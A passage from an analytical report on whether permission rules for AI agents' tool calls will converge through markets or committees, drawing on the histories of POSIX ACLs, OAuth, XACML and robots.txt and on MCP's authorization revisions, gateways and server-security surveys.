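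Moving standards work to a smaller body may not make it faster. Tim Berners-Lee cited delays at the IETF as a main reason for founding the World Wide Web Consortium, and similar consortia multiplied in the following years. But Simcoe found that consortia are also slow when their members have conflicting interests in commercially important technology.

Waiting may also improve the result. In a model by Farrell and Simcoe (2009), each firm knows how good its own proposal is but cannot prove it to the others, and waiting tends to select the better proposal. Sometimes, though, the improvement doesn't justify the delay, and picking a proposal at random straight away would be better. A neutral outsider with the power to break a deadlock can do better than either approach, even without knowing which proposal is best. Reducing each firm's private stake in the outcome shortens the wait and can also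 give firms more reason to improve their proposals.

Markets can also be slow. Buyers who fear choosing the losing standard may delay buying, and Farrell and Simcoe cite evidence that the announcement of DIVX, a rival video disc format, temporarily slowed the adoption of DVD. Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2006), in *Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war*, studied 56K modems, which came out in two incompatible versions. Internet providers were less likely to adopt the version that more of their competitors had chosen, because they wanted to differ from their rivals, and this helped keep the market split. A formal standard that combined elements of both versions eventually ended the contest. The market in the 1988 model is quicker partly because it includes only two firms, both with strong incentives to act, and no buyers who can wait.

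Negotiated standards are common. Farrell and Simcoe report that Biddle, White and Woods identified 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop and estimated that consortia produced 44% of them, accredited standards bodies 36% and individual companies 20%. This count includes only standards that reached a product, so it does not measure how many committees failed. Some of the committees that succeeded may have ratified a design that had already won in the market.

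### Rival coalitions and mixed routes

Firms that dislike a committee's direction can leave and form another. Van Wegberg (2003), in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions*, argues that this has benefits as well as costs. A "grand coalition" of the whole industry is more likely to produce a single standard, but it has more proposals to compare, more people to consult and more members who may gain by stalling. Smaller coalitions have less to argue about, and their members have a reason to settle because they fear a rival will publish first. The risk is that the coalitions choose different standards, though this risk is smaller if the losing side then adopts the faster group's standard, which van Wegberg notes sometimes happens.

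Rivalry over the Unix operating system shows how such a split begins. In early 1988 AT&T, which owned Unix, agreed with Sun Microsystems to merge two versions of it, and other makers feared that the pair would gain a permanent lead. That May, seven of them, including IBM and Hewlett-Packard, announced the Open Software Foundation to develop an alternative. Saloner reports that each sponsor pledged $4.5 million a year for three years. By October a second group of companies had formed around AT&T. The two groups had still not agreed on a standard in December, when Saloner wrote that there was a substantial possibility of two sets of standards, although both groups said they wanted open systems.

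A committee under pressure can also agree on what Van Wegberg calls a meta-standard, which fixes some features of a design and leaves the details open. Farrell and Simcoe describe similar "framework" standards with options that each vendor fills in. These reduce delay and make converters cheaper to build. For permissions, however, the details most likely to be left open are the ones vendors have already built differently, such as conflict rules and defaults. Vendors would then share a format for rules, but the same rule could have different effects in their products.

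Combining the two routes need not weaken a standard in this way. The IETF's informal motto, "rough consensus and running code", encourages firms to build and test a design while the committee is still discussing it. A large buyer can also influence which standard wins. *Market- and committee-based mechanisms in the creation and diffusion of global industry* (Funk and Methe, 2001) examines mobile telephony, where a large country's or region's choice of a single standard immediately raised forecasts of its number of users, and other countries then adopted it too. A government or a large cloud customer could do something similar for agent permissions by requiring one rule format in its contracts, without designing the format itself.

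### Do the assumptions fit agent permissions?

The 1988 model has two firms and two designs, but agent permissions involve gateway vendors, model developers, cloud companies, makers of tool servers and the organisations that write the rules. More parties make both routes harder. With ten sellers, any two can split the market by committing to different designs in the same month, and any one can block agreement in a committee that needs consensus. A dominant platform could avoid both problems by imposing its own design, which Farrell and Simcoe treat as a separate route to compatibility. Imposing a design is quick, but the quality of the result and the competition afterwards depend on who is in charge.

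The least realistic assumption is the payoff of 0 for incompatibility. All MCP gateways read the same kind of request, so a gateway can sit in front of a server whose developer has never heard of the gateway's rule format. For a company that controls only its own agents, a framework nobody else uses may be nearly as good as a shared one. Incompatibility becomes a burden when the company changes supplier, merges with another or lets its agents act inside a partner's systems, because somebody must then reconcile two sets of rules.

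Good converters can also reduce that loss, which makes the market a better route, but they make a single standard less likely. Suppose a rule translator raises the payoff for incompatibility in the example from 0 to 1.5. Firms become more willing to commit to their own designs, and the market's chance of reaching a common standard drops from 74% to 44%. Yet the market's value to each firm rises from 1.75 to 1.92, close to the committee's 1.96. If translation raised the payoff above 2, neither firm would have reason to follow the other.

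The figure of 1.5 applies only if the rules are translated correctly. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of device drivers, the programs that translate between an operating system and hardware such as printers, which many people believe are the most common cause of system failures. A mistranslated rule is harder to notice than a failed printer. Vendors may also block converters, or make them work in only one direction so that customers can import their rules but not export them.

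Buyers can also use several systems at once, which economists call multi-homing. Shops do this when they accept several payment cards, which keeps each card useful even though the card networks are separate. With permissions, however, the effect depends on how the gateways are arranged. If a call must pass through two gateways in a row, both must allow it, so adding the second can make the combined policy stricter but never looser, which is fairly safe. But if different agents go through different gateways, the same database may accidentally be open to one agent and closed to another.

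Choosing a permission format is also less final than the irrevocable commitment in the model. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules changed between 2025 and 2026, and a vendor can support both an old format and a new one during a transition. This makes an early mistake easier for vendors to correct, but it helps their customers less because they still have to translate their rules.

The hardest assumption to repair is that only the interests of the two firms choosing the standard count, since the model adds up their payoffs alone. A permission rule also affects people who have no part in the choice, such as a patient whose records an agent can read or a supplier whose invoices it can alter. If two vendors agree on a default that saves their customers trouble but lets agents reach too much data, that counts as a success in the model, and a committee would reach this bad agreement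 more reliably than a market would.

A market offers no sure protection either. *Does the market kill bad ideas?* models two firms, one of which has private information about its own protocol. In this model, the market rewards good ideas but may fail to eliminate bad ones, whereas a committee leads the informed firm to disclose what it knows. That is an advantage when a vendor knows of a weakness in its own conflict rule. But disclosure helps outsiders only if someone on the committee objects on their behalf, and van Wegberg observes that a coalition can speed up its decisions by leaving out the participants who would slow them down.

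## What happened to earlier standards for permissions?

Four earlier attempts to standardise permissions began in different ways. Unix's file permissions spread through use, and a committee later tried to extend them. A few web developers started OAuth, a committee started the policy language XACML, and one person proposed robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask web crawlers to stay away from parts of a site. The four can be compared by who moved first, how long agreement took, what the parties agreed on, and what stayed incompatible.

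### Unix mode bits and the POSIX drafts

A Unix file carries three sets of permissions: one for its owner, one for a group of users and one for everyone else. Each set can include read, write and execute, so nine "mode bits" cover all the permissions. SynapBus dates the scheme to March 1970 without giving a source. The bits spread with Unix, and all systems that follow POSIX, a family of standards for Unix-like operating systems, now use them.

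Unix's nine permission bits cannot express a rule such as "the group may read this file, and Joe may also write to it". *POSIX Access Control Lists on Linux* (Grünbacher, 2003) describes how administrators worked around this by setting up groups that matched no real team, and how some programs added their own permission systems. Several vendors introduced access control lists (ACLs), which can set permissions for individual users and groups, but different vendors' ACLs were only partly compatible.

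A POSIX working group tried to standardise these lists. According to *Standards Update Part 5* (1989), by January 1989 it had agreed how to represent a list and order its entries, after disputes dating from the group's creation. But its task was broader, and the final text, IEEE's *Draft Standard for Information Technology*, also covers audit records, the division of an administrator's powers, mandatory access control and information labels. The sponsoring committee withdrew its support in January 1998, at least nine years after work began, when the group had reached draft 17.

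Zions (1999), in *Security extensions to Posix*, blamed the draft's failure on three things. Vendors already had conflicting interfaces, and the few customers who used them would not pay for a change. Other parts of the draft were entirely new, and he believed no vendor had tried them because no customer wanted them. Some of the work also served US government security criteria that were losing importance. Zions thought the part on access control lists might have passed years earlier if the participants had been willing to separate it from the rest. He chaired another POSIX group but wrote in a personal capacity, so this is an informed opinion.

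The unfinished draft spread anyway. The committee allowed its publication, Linux developers added the lists to their kernel in November 2002, and FreeBSD included them in a release in January 2003. One attraction was that the lists worked safely with older programs that use only the nine permission bits. The draft redefines the group's bits as an upper limit on what any named user or group can do. Suppose the group may read a file and Joe may read and write it. The group's bits then show "read and write" to an older program. If the program removes "write", Joe can no longer write to the file. If it restores "write", Joe can write again, but the group still can't.

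SynapBus claims that the industry spent fifteen years slowly converging on POSIX ACLs. This is roughly right for Unix-like systems, since about fourteen years passed between the 1989 agreement and the releases for Linux and FreeBSD. But these systems converged on unratified drafts, and Solaris followed an earlier one than Linux did. Grünbacher also reports subtle differences among the implementations.

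The claim is wrong for the industry as a whole, because Windows kept a different model with a different rule for resolving conflicts. Suppose a list lets Joe read a file and lets the staff group, to which he belongs, read and write it. Under the POSIX draft, only Joe's own entry counts because it matches him most closely, so he cannot write. On Windows, permissions add up, so he can write unless another entry denies it. Even specialists can describe the POSIX rule imprecisely. Macklem (2026), in *POSIX Draft ACL support for Network File System Version 4*, says the POSIX model grants a permission if any entry allows it, subject to the upper limit, which taken literally would let Joe write. Macklem calls the description brief and refers readers to Grünbacher for the details.

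The difference became a practical problem when machines began to share files. In version 2 of the Network File System (NFS), a protocol for using files stored on another machine, the user's machine used the nine bits to make some access decisions itself. If the server used lists, the user's machine could occasionally show someone a file that the server would have withheld. Version 3 added a way to request the server's decision, which works whatever rules the server uses. But it had no way to transfer the lists themselves, so vendors added their own extensions, which were incompatible with each other.

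NFS version 4 did include access control lists, but modelled them on those of Windows. In 2003, Grünbacher complained that its designers had mostly ignored the POSIX lists, and judged a proposed translation between the two impractical. IETF's *ACLs within the NFSv4 Protocols* (2026) still defines the lists by a structure derived from Windows. In a proposal dated 7 September 2026, Macklem reports that attempts at translation have failed because the two models differ in meaning. A client that stores a list on a server and reads it back will often receive a different list. Macklem proposes that NFS carry POSIX lists separately, without translating them, and FreeBSD's developers have already built some support for this, according to the change note *nfs*. More than 28 years after the POSIX committee gave up, both kinds of list remain in use, and another committee is working out how to carry both.

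### OAuth

OAuth also began with incompatible systems. In the summer of 2005, Google started work on AuthSub, a proprietary way for users to give other websites access to their Google accounts. Google (2008) reported that hundreds of websites had used it. Yahoo, AOL, Flickr, Facebook and Microsoft had their own systems.

Chris Messina, who announced the first public draft of OAuth in September 2007, said that few independent developers could support every permission scheme, so most asked users for their passwords. A site with the password could do anything the user could. The user could block a site only by changing the password, which also blocked every other site that used that password.

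An administrator could often work with one system's file permissions and ignore the rest, but web developers had to deal with several companies' rules because their products connected those companies' services. Laughing Meme's *Flickr, Twitter, OAuth* (2009) is a first-hand account by a developer who had already implemented Google's and Amazon's schemes before wanting to send photos from Flickr to Twitter. Developers like this ran into the incompatibility every week, and some of them worked at the companies that could fix it.

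OAuth began around November 2006 at Twitter, which wanted to let outside programs access its users' accounts without their passwords. A small group of developers drew on existing schemes and had a stable version 1.0 by October 2007, according to *The OAuth 1.0 Protocol* (Hammer-Lahav, 2010). Twitter, Pownce and Dopplr, all small at the time, were among the first services to pledge support. Google announced support on its gadget platform in November 2008.

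OAuth took about eleven months, which is quick for a standard but was still too slow for Twitter. In a comment posted on Willison (2008), someone who claims to have raised the original concern behind OAuth complains that Twitter's API became popular before OAuth was ready, by which time many users' passwords were scattered around the web.

The formal standard took much longer. The IETF published the community's design, OAuth 1.0, in April 2010, but only as an informational document. Its own version, OAuth 2.0, followed in October 2012, five years after the community's first stable release. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) states that the new version is not backward compatible with OAuth 1.0 and shares very few implementation details with it. Developers who had adopted the first version therefore had to support both protocols or rewrite their code.

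OAuth 2.0 also came with an unusual warning from Hardt that the framework, on its own, was "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations". It had many optional parts and left some necessary ones wholly or partly undefined, such as how a client registers with a server and finds the server's addresses, so developers had to configure each client by hand for each service. The IETF expected later profiles to fill the gaps. MCP's authorization rules are one such profile. Agents need it because they often connect to servers that no developer configured them for.

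The warning proved accurate. In *So you implemented an OAuth 2.0 API*, Parecki (2015) reported that most implementations did not work together, though they were often similar enough for developers to move between them without learning many new concepts. OAuth implementations had therefore converged on an architecture, but only partly on a format.

Each service was left to choose its own scope names, among other things. The authorization server should document its scopes, but it may ignore some or all of those that a client requests. Hardt doesn't explain why the names were left open, but two reasons seem plausible. A photo site and a health-records service have few operations in common, so a shared vocabulary would first have required a shared description of what online services do. There was also little demand for a shared vocabulary. A developer who wanted to print photos from a particular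 site had to read that site's documentation anyway and could find the scope names there.

This reasoning is weaker for agents. When an agent chooses among thousands of tools, no developer reads each server's documentation in advance, and an administrator who wants to forbid all deletions has to find out the name for deletion on each server.

OAuth's scope format also avoided the problem of conflicting rules, which file systems handled in different ways. Each scope in a token can only add access, so the order of scopes makes no difference and OAuth needs no rule for resolving conflicts. However, this means a scope cannot express an exception.

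### XACML

XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, began in a committee at OASIS, a consortium that publishes standards for business software. Work started in 2001, and OASIS approved version 1.0 in 2003 and reached version 3.0 in 2013. The first version took about two years, far less than the POSIX group spent on its unfinished drafts.

The committee's XACML standard defines a file format for rules, which permit or deny an action under conditions on the attributes of the person, the resource, the action and the circumstances, such as the time of day. It also defines how a program requests a decision and the four possible answers: permit, deny, not applicable, and indeterminate, which covers errors such as a missing attribute. The standard separates the component that makes the decision from the one that enforces it, as many agent gateways now do.

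XACML also requires each policy to state its conflict rule, which it calls a combining algorithm. "Deny-overrides" works like the conflict rule in agent-mcp-gateway, and "first-applicable" works like the one in AgentGate. Because the rule is in the policy file, another conforming engine should reach the same decision from the same information, which on paper is convergence of meaning.

Some large organisations adopted XACML, but it never became the usual way to write permissions, the way OAuth did for connecting online accounts. It is hard to measure exactly how widely XACML is used because companies rarely publish how their internal permissions work. The common explanations for its limited adoption are therefore more practitioners' judgements than research findings.

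Critics often blame XACML's failure to become the default on its use of XML, a verbose text format. A comparison that fits on one line of a modern policy language can take a dozen lines in XACML. This probably put developers off, but it cannot be the only reason, because XACML still did not become the default after later work produced a compact notation for policies and a JSON format for requests.

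The work of connecting applications seems a better explanation. If a program contains its own rules for who may see a record, developers have to rewrite it to query an outside engine and send that engine every attribute the policy uses. A company can do this for software it wrote, but often not for software it bought. Agent gateways avoid much of this work because MCP calls already share a common format and pass through a point where a proxy can block them.

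Each buyer also benefited only modestly from a common policy language. OAuth became more useful to a website with every service that adopted it, but XACML had only weak network effects, as do the rule formats of agent gateways. It mainly helped customers who changed supplier, and their policies transferred without rework only if the new system used the same attributes. XACML specifies how to test whether someone's role is "manager", but not who counts as a manager or which database stores that information.

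Dumbris suggests that XACML had an indirect influence, because OAuth's scopes took ideas from it. He gives no source, and the scopes that Hardt describes lack XACML's distinctive features, which are conditions, denials and combining algorithms.

### robots.txt

Martijn Koster defined the Robots Exclusion Protocol in 1994 so that website owners could tell crawlers, the programs that search engines use to read the web, which pages to leave alone. An owner puts a text file named robots.txt at the top level of the site:

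```
User-agent: examplebot
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/public/
```

The IETF published a formal standard for robots.txt on 9 September 2022, according to the document's history (IETF, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, 2022). The convention was by then 28 years old. The standard began as a draft by individuals, including Koster, rather than in a working group. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) kept the original method and added a formal grammar and instructions for handling errors and caching the file.

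These additions cover the kinds of detail that permission frameworks differ on. When several rules match an address, the crawler follows the longest one, so in the example it may read `/drafts/public/a.html` but not `/drafts/b.html`. If an "allow" and a "disallow" rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow "allow". If no rule matches, it may read the page. But if a server error prevents the crawler from fetching robots.txt, it must assume the whole site is off limits, at least at first.

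Counting characters is a crude way to rank rules, but it settles cases that "most specific wins" leaves open. In the earlier clash between `get_*` and `*_user`, `*_user` would win by six characters to five. That choice is arbitrary, but every program can make it the same way. The default of allowing whatever no rule mentions would transfer less well, because it is sensible for pages that a site has already published but much less so for tools that can delete a database.

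A crawler followed robots.txt only if its operator chose to have it fetch the file, find the section with its name and obey the rules there. The protocol gives sites no way to enforce those rules. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" them and that they "are not a form of access authorization". They advise owners who need real protection to use something else, such as a password, and warn that listing a private path in the file makes its location public. A crawler also chooses its own name, much as an agent does in agent-mcp-gateway, so a site can't use the name to verify who is asking.

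A search company may obey robots.txt even though it is voluntary, because doing so takes little effort and site owners can block a crawler that ignores it. An operator who wants the forbidden pages and does not mind a bad reputation has no such reason to comply. The long life of robots.txt therefore shows that a very small format can last for decades without a committee, but not that a voluntary rule can restrain an agent under an attacker's influence.

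### What the four cases support

| Case | Who moved first | How long agreement took | What the parties agreed on | What stayed incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Unix, then vendors with their own lists | at least nine years of drafting, with no standard | the nine mode bits and, informally, a draft for lists | POSIX and Windows lists |
| OAuth | Google, Yahoo, Flickr and others separately | about one year for version 1.0, five more for 2.0 | how a client obtains and uses a token | scope names and many optional parts |
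| XACML | a committee | about two years for version 1.0 | a policy language, requests and conflict rules | attribute names, and all the systems that never adopted it |
| robots.txt | one developer | 28 years from proposal to formal standard | a small file format, with matching rules and defaults | whether a crawler obeys |

SynapBus predicts that an agreed standard will arrive faster than one left to the market, but these histories only partly support that prediction. The small group behind OAuth 1.0 agreed quickly, with working designs to copy and firsthand experience of the problems incompatibility caused. The XACML group also agreed fairly quickly, but its published standard did little for convergence because few companies had a pressing reason to adopt it. The POSIX group had more time than either and never finished its standard.

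The breadth of the task seems to have mattered as much as the route. The POSIX group tied its access control lists to four other projects, and none of the five became a formal standard. OAuth's designers left out the meaning of scopes and succeeded with the rest. A group working on agent permissions could likewise agree first on how to identify an agent or request a permission decision, and leave the rule language until later. The risk is that the group never agrees on that language, since services still choose their own scope names 14 years after OAuth 2.0.

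The cases also suggest that a shared format for agent permissions would probably gain users soonest among companies whose agents act inside other companies' systems. OAuth's users had to deal with several companies' systems at once, while the owner of an XACML policy or a file server could mostly ignore other companies' systems.

These four cases are not enough to estimate a success rate for permission standards. They are cases people still write about, so the sample leaves out proposals that have been forgotten. The rate would also depend on how success is defined, since OAuth established a common way to obtain tokens but not a common vocabulary for permissions. Even if the four were a random sample and exactly two had clearly succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7% to 93%.

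## How far has the market already converged?

By late 2026 the market had settled on MCP for connecting agents to tools and, more loosely, on OAuth for authorizing those connections, but it had not settled on rules for individual tools.

### From Anthropic's protocol to a shared one

Two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, began work on MCP in July 2024 and released it that November, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all adopted it by March 2026. The same MCP server works with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, so each new client gave developers more reason to build servers, and each new server made it harder to launch a rival protocol. In terms of Farrell and Saloner's market game, Anthropic committed first and the others followed rather than introduce their own protocols.

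A shared institution followed in December 2025, when the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation. The Sociable's *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins* lists the foundation's first three projects: MCP from Anthropic, AGENTS.md (a convention for giving coding agents written instructions) from OpenAI, and the agent framework goose from Block. David Nalley, an Amazon employee, became chair of the governing board in February 2026, when the foundation had 146 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). By 22 October it had 305 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). These numbers show broad interest, but a company can join without using MCP in its products.

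MCP's procedures have also come to resemble those of a standards body. According to the release-candidate notes from Model Context Protocol (2026), a deprecated feature must keep working for at least twelve months. A proposed change to the standard cannot become final until the shared test suite includes a test for it.

### What the adoption figures count

The usual measure of MCP's adoption is downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. On 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its four main SDKs. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million, up fourfold that year. AI Central's figure for February was 97 million, but it covered only the Python and TypeScript SDKs.

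Download counts don't measure how many people or companies use MCP. An automated build system may fetch the same library every time it tests a program, so one company can generate thousands of downloads. The figures also don't show whether servers built with these libraries check tokens, let alone permissions for individual tools.

Counts of servers in a public registry may include abandoned ones, and they miss servers that companies build for themselves and never publish. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 17,190 for which it found a usable GitHub address, 2,548 pointed to a repository that was no longer there. *MCP Registry Census*, one person's daily count, had 25,423 servers on 28 August, and about 90% of their publishers had published only one. Claude's own directory lists just over 950.

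Evidence of actual use is scarcer. In the July announcement, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, said that agents made nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its product each month. The marketing agency Digital Applied says that no public data compares MCP's share of use with that of other protocols. The best evidence that MCP has won is therefore the list of rivals that support it.

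### The authorization rules, revision by revision

MCP launched without authorization rules, and each of the four later revisions added or changed such rules. The history below draws on *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026).

| Revision | Main change to authorization |
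|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | None: each developer decided what to do |
| 26 March 2025 | An OAuth 2.1 procedure for servers reached over HTTP, with automatic registration of clients recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | A standard way to find a server's authorization server, and tokens valid for only one MCP server |
| 25 November 2025 | Client metadata documents became the preferred way to identify a client |
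| 28 July 2026 | Six smaller changes, and the deprecation of automatic registration |

Without the June 2025 change, a malicious server could obtain a token meant for another service and use it there.

The last two revisions changed how an authorization server recognises a client, the program that asks for access. Under Dynamic Client Registration, the client registers itself automatically and receives an identifier. Under the newer method, the identifier is a web address where the server reads a document about the client. As Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* explains, a client's identity then comes from control of a web domain, and the server's operator has to decide which domains to accept. According to Jaiswal's (2026) migration guide, *MCP 2026-07-28*, the older method will keep working until at least July 2027.

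The six other authorization changes of July 2026 are these:

1. Authorization servers should identify themselves when they send back the code from a sign-in, and clients must check any such identification before they use the code. This makes it harder for an attacker to trick a client into sending one server's code to another.
2. A client that registers automatically must state whether it is a web application or a native one. Some authorization servers had assumed that every client was a web application, and refused to send users back to programs on their own machines.
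3. A client must store its credentials separately for each authorization server, and register again if an MCP server switches to a new one.
4. The rules now explain how to request refresh tokens, which let a client obtain new access tokens without another sign-in, from servers that use the OpenID Connect sign-in standard.
5. When a server demands further scopes, the client requests them together with the scopes it had already requested.
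6. The rules clarify the web address at which a client looks for an authorization server's description.

None of the six changes determines which tools a scope covers. The fifth may even work against narrow permissions, because an agent that needs write access for one task could then keep both read and write access until its token expires.

The changes that broke existing software were mostly in other parts of the protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the revision removed the handshake that opened each connection and the session identifier that linked later requests to it. Every request now carries its own protocol version and list of client capabilities. Developers whose servers stored information under the session identifier had to rewrite those servers. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes the effect on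 advertising technology. Other developers had less to do because the main SDKs remained backwards compatible, as GitHub (2026) told users of its own server.

The loss of sessions also moved a security risk into each developer's code. For instance, a server that needs to remember a shopping cart now gives the agent a label for the cart, which the agent sends back as an ordinary argument. If the server treated the label as proof of identity, someone who guessed it could take over the cart. The new rules forbid using the label as proof of identity, and Descope explains that servers should store such data under both the label and the verified user's identifier.

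### Enterprise-managed authorization

In the ordinary OAuth procedure, each employee approves each client's access to each server. A company with hundreds of employees and dozens of servers soon has thousands of separate approvals, and an administrator who wants to withdraw access must find them one at a time. Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension to MCP, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system that already handles sign-ins to its other applications. Descope describes four steps:

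1. An employee signs in to the MCP client through the identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra.
2. When the client needs access to an MCP server, it asks the identity provider instead of showing the employee a consent screen.
3. The identity provider applies the administrator's policy and, if the policy permits the connection, issues a signed statement of the employee's identity.
4. The MCP server's authorization server checks the statement and issues an access token with its own scopes.

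The extension existed before the July 2026 revision made it an official MCP extension. According to Anthropic, an administrator can authorize a connection to Claude once, and employees then get access through their existing groups. GitHub reports that the code editor VS Code supports the extension too, and Descope, which sells software for it, cites a production rollout at Atlassian.

This gives a company one place to grant and withdraw access to servers, but it can control tools only as finely as each server's scopes allow. If one scope covers both reading and deleting files, the identity provider cannot allow reading while forbidding deletion. Employees also lose a chance to notice an unwanted connection, so a mistake in the administrator's policy affects everyone in the group.

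### Filtering calls by their headers

The headers that the July 2026 revision requires make the simplest kind of gateway check much easier. A request to merge a pull request now includes these two:

```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: merge_pull_request
```

A gateway can check a call's headers against a list of permitted tools and refuse the call if the tool isn't listed. Ordinary web proxies can filter headers too, so a company could enforce a simple list of tools without buying a product made for agents.

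A dishonest client might put `get_file` in the header and `merge_pull_request` in the body, so servers must reject any request where the two don't match. A gateway that reads only the headers relies on the server to check this, so a company that doesn't control the server has a reason to keep reading the body.

The headers name the tool but not the agent that calls it. A client may include its name elsewhere in the request, but *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) points out that this name is only descriptive and not an authenticated identity. A rule for one particular agent needs some other proof of which agent is calling.

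### Where the agreement stops

Clients and servers now mostly use the same methods to list tools, call them and, where a server requires a token, obtain one. Agreement is also growing on where to enforce permissions. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft and the US National Security Agency both recommend checking identity and scope in a layer in front of all servers, instead of relying on each server's developer to do it.

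Dhamsania also writes, correctly, that MCP never standardised what callers may touch. Dhamsania's claim that it never standardised how to prove who is calling is too strong, because the OAuth procedure identifies the user, though not the agent, on servers that adopt it. The names of scopes and tools, the decision that a given rule produces, and the duty to enforce any rule remain unstandardised.

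Tool names are a weak basis for permission rules because the official registry does not record tools. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records. An administrator who blocks `delete_branch` cannot use the registry to check whether a server's latest version still has a tool with that name, or whether the tool still does the same thing.

The registry records each server's description, software packages and web addresses, and these details change often. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed at least one of these details, and 370 had moved to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Kraishan treats such a move as the closest visible equivalent to a trusted server turning malicious. Many of these servers may just have changed hosting company, but MCP does not alert clients that have already installed a server when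 it moves.

### How many deployed servers use authorization

Zhou and colleagues made the most careful measurement of live servers. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each an MCP handshake, and 7,973 replied as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake. Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% exposed their tools without any authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29.00% used a fixed token or key.

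Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested a smaller group of live servers in July 2026, and Kraishan scanned the source code of registered servers instead of contacting them. Their results look very different:

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live public servers | 40.55% had no authentication; 69.55% had no OAuth |
| Padilla | 414 live public servers | 91.8% had no OAuth |
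| Kraishan | source code of 14,353 registered servers | 9.57% appeared to accept network connections without authentication |

Padilla's 91.8% should be compared with the larger study's 69.55%, not its 40.55%, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. The remaining gap may come from which servers were tested. Padilla confirmed 640 servers but tested only 414 of them, and servers without a login are easier to test. Many servers were also short-lived, with 41.6% of those in one round of measurement gone three days later.

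Kraishan's figure is much lower partly because the registry includes programs that run on a user's own machine and accept no network connections. The figure is also an estimate based on patterns in code. Kraishan checked 42 of these warnings by hand and found that 30 were correct. At that rate, the 9.57% would fall to about 6.8%.

The larger study covers only servers visible from the public internet, and it gives an abandoned demonstration the same weight as a service with millions of users. In a random selection of the unauthenticated servers, Zhou and colleagues found mostly tests or demonstrations, although one server exposed more than 5,000 customer records. The full sample also includes duplicates. Of the 1,118 servers that offered automatic registration, the researchers later removed 387 as redundant.

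Zhou and colleagues were able to fully test 119 servers that use OAuth, and found at least one flaw in how each server used it. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of them, which supports MCP's later decision to deprecate that feature. But the study included only servers that offered automatic registration, so that percentage does not apply to OAuth servers in general.

There appears to be no sound study of how many deployed servers follow each revision of MCP. The nearest evidence is old and covers clients. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 95 of 341 clients supported the recommended way of connecting over HTTP in August 2025, about five months after MCP deprecated the previous one. Repeating the survey by Zhou and colleagues would now require a new method, because the latest revision removed the handshake they used to recognise servers.

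It is also unclear how many servers restrict individual tools. Kraishan's scanner looked for servers with excessively broad access, but only 10 of the 42 warnings checked by hand were correct, so its results are too unreliable for a useful estimate.

Kraishan found little sign that users are pushing the market towards safer servers by choosing them. A server's number of GitHub stars was almost unrelated to its number of security warnings. In a model that accounted for the age and size of the code, popular servers had somewhat lower odds of a serious warning. However, only 56% of all the warnings checked by hand were correct, and that many errors could hide a stronger relationship.

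### One gateway or many?

Gateways are becoming more alike and more numerous. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure*, agentgateway puts several tool servers behind one address, checks callers' credentials, applies rules to individual tools, limits request rates and keeps logs. In a July 2026 announcement, Microsoft describes a similar product with one MCP address and central control of identity and governance. The gateways from Google Cloud and Ping Identity are much like Microsoft's.

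The Agentic AI Foundation at first seemed to favour agentgateway. The software company Solo.io created agentgateway and gave it to the Linux Foundation in August 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025). It became the Agentic AI Foundation's fourth project on 4 June 2026 (agentgateway, 2026). The foundation's executive director, Mazin Gilbert, argued that gateway technology does not set vendors apart, and that they should standardise on agentgateway instead of each building the same functions. *AAIF Adds AI Gateway to Open Source Project Portfolio* reports his view that there were too many fragmented approaches.

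Three months later the foundation accepted a second gateway. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Envoy AI Gateway becomes Agent Router and joins AAIF* (2026) reports that engineers at Bloomberg and the software company Tetrate helped start the project, and that eleven organisations publicly acknowledge using it. Both gateways route calls to MCP tools and control access to them, but the foundation did not announce a common rule format for the two.

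The foundation's support still gives agentgateway some advantages. Solo.io's competitors can adopt the software without depending on a rival, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets them build it into their own products. If enough of them did so, agentgateway's rule language and its practice of letting denials override permissions could become a standard through use alone. So far there is more evidence of development than of use. The Agentic AI Foundation's project page, *agentgateway*, lists 704 contributors from 166 organisations, but it doesn't give the number of companies that run the gateway or write tool-level rules for it.

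Even if every vendor adopted agentgateway, their rules could remain incompatible. The gateway can let an outside policy system decide whether to allow each call, so two vendors could use the same gateway code and still sell customers different rule languages.

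## What are the standards bodies producing, and do their efforts fit together?

Standards bodies have so far worked mostly on how to identify an agent and how a user passes authority to it. Their documents on these subjects fit together fairly well, partly because the same people write several of them. None of the main efforts offers a common language for rules about which tool calls an agent may make, and one deliberately leaves it out.

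### The OAuth group and its 32 drafts

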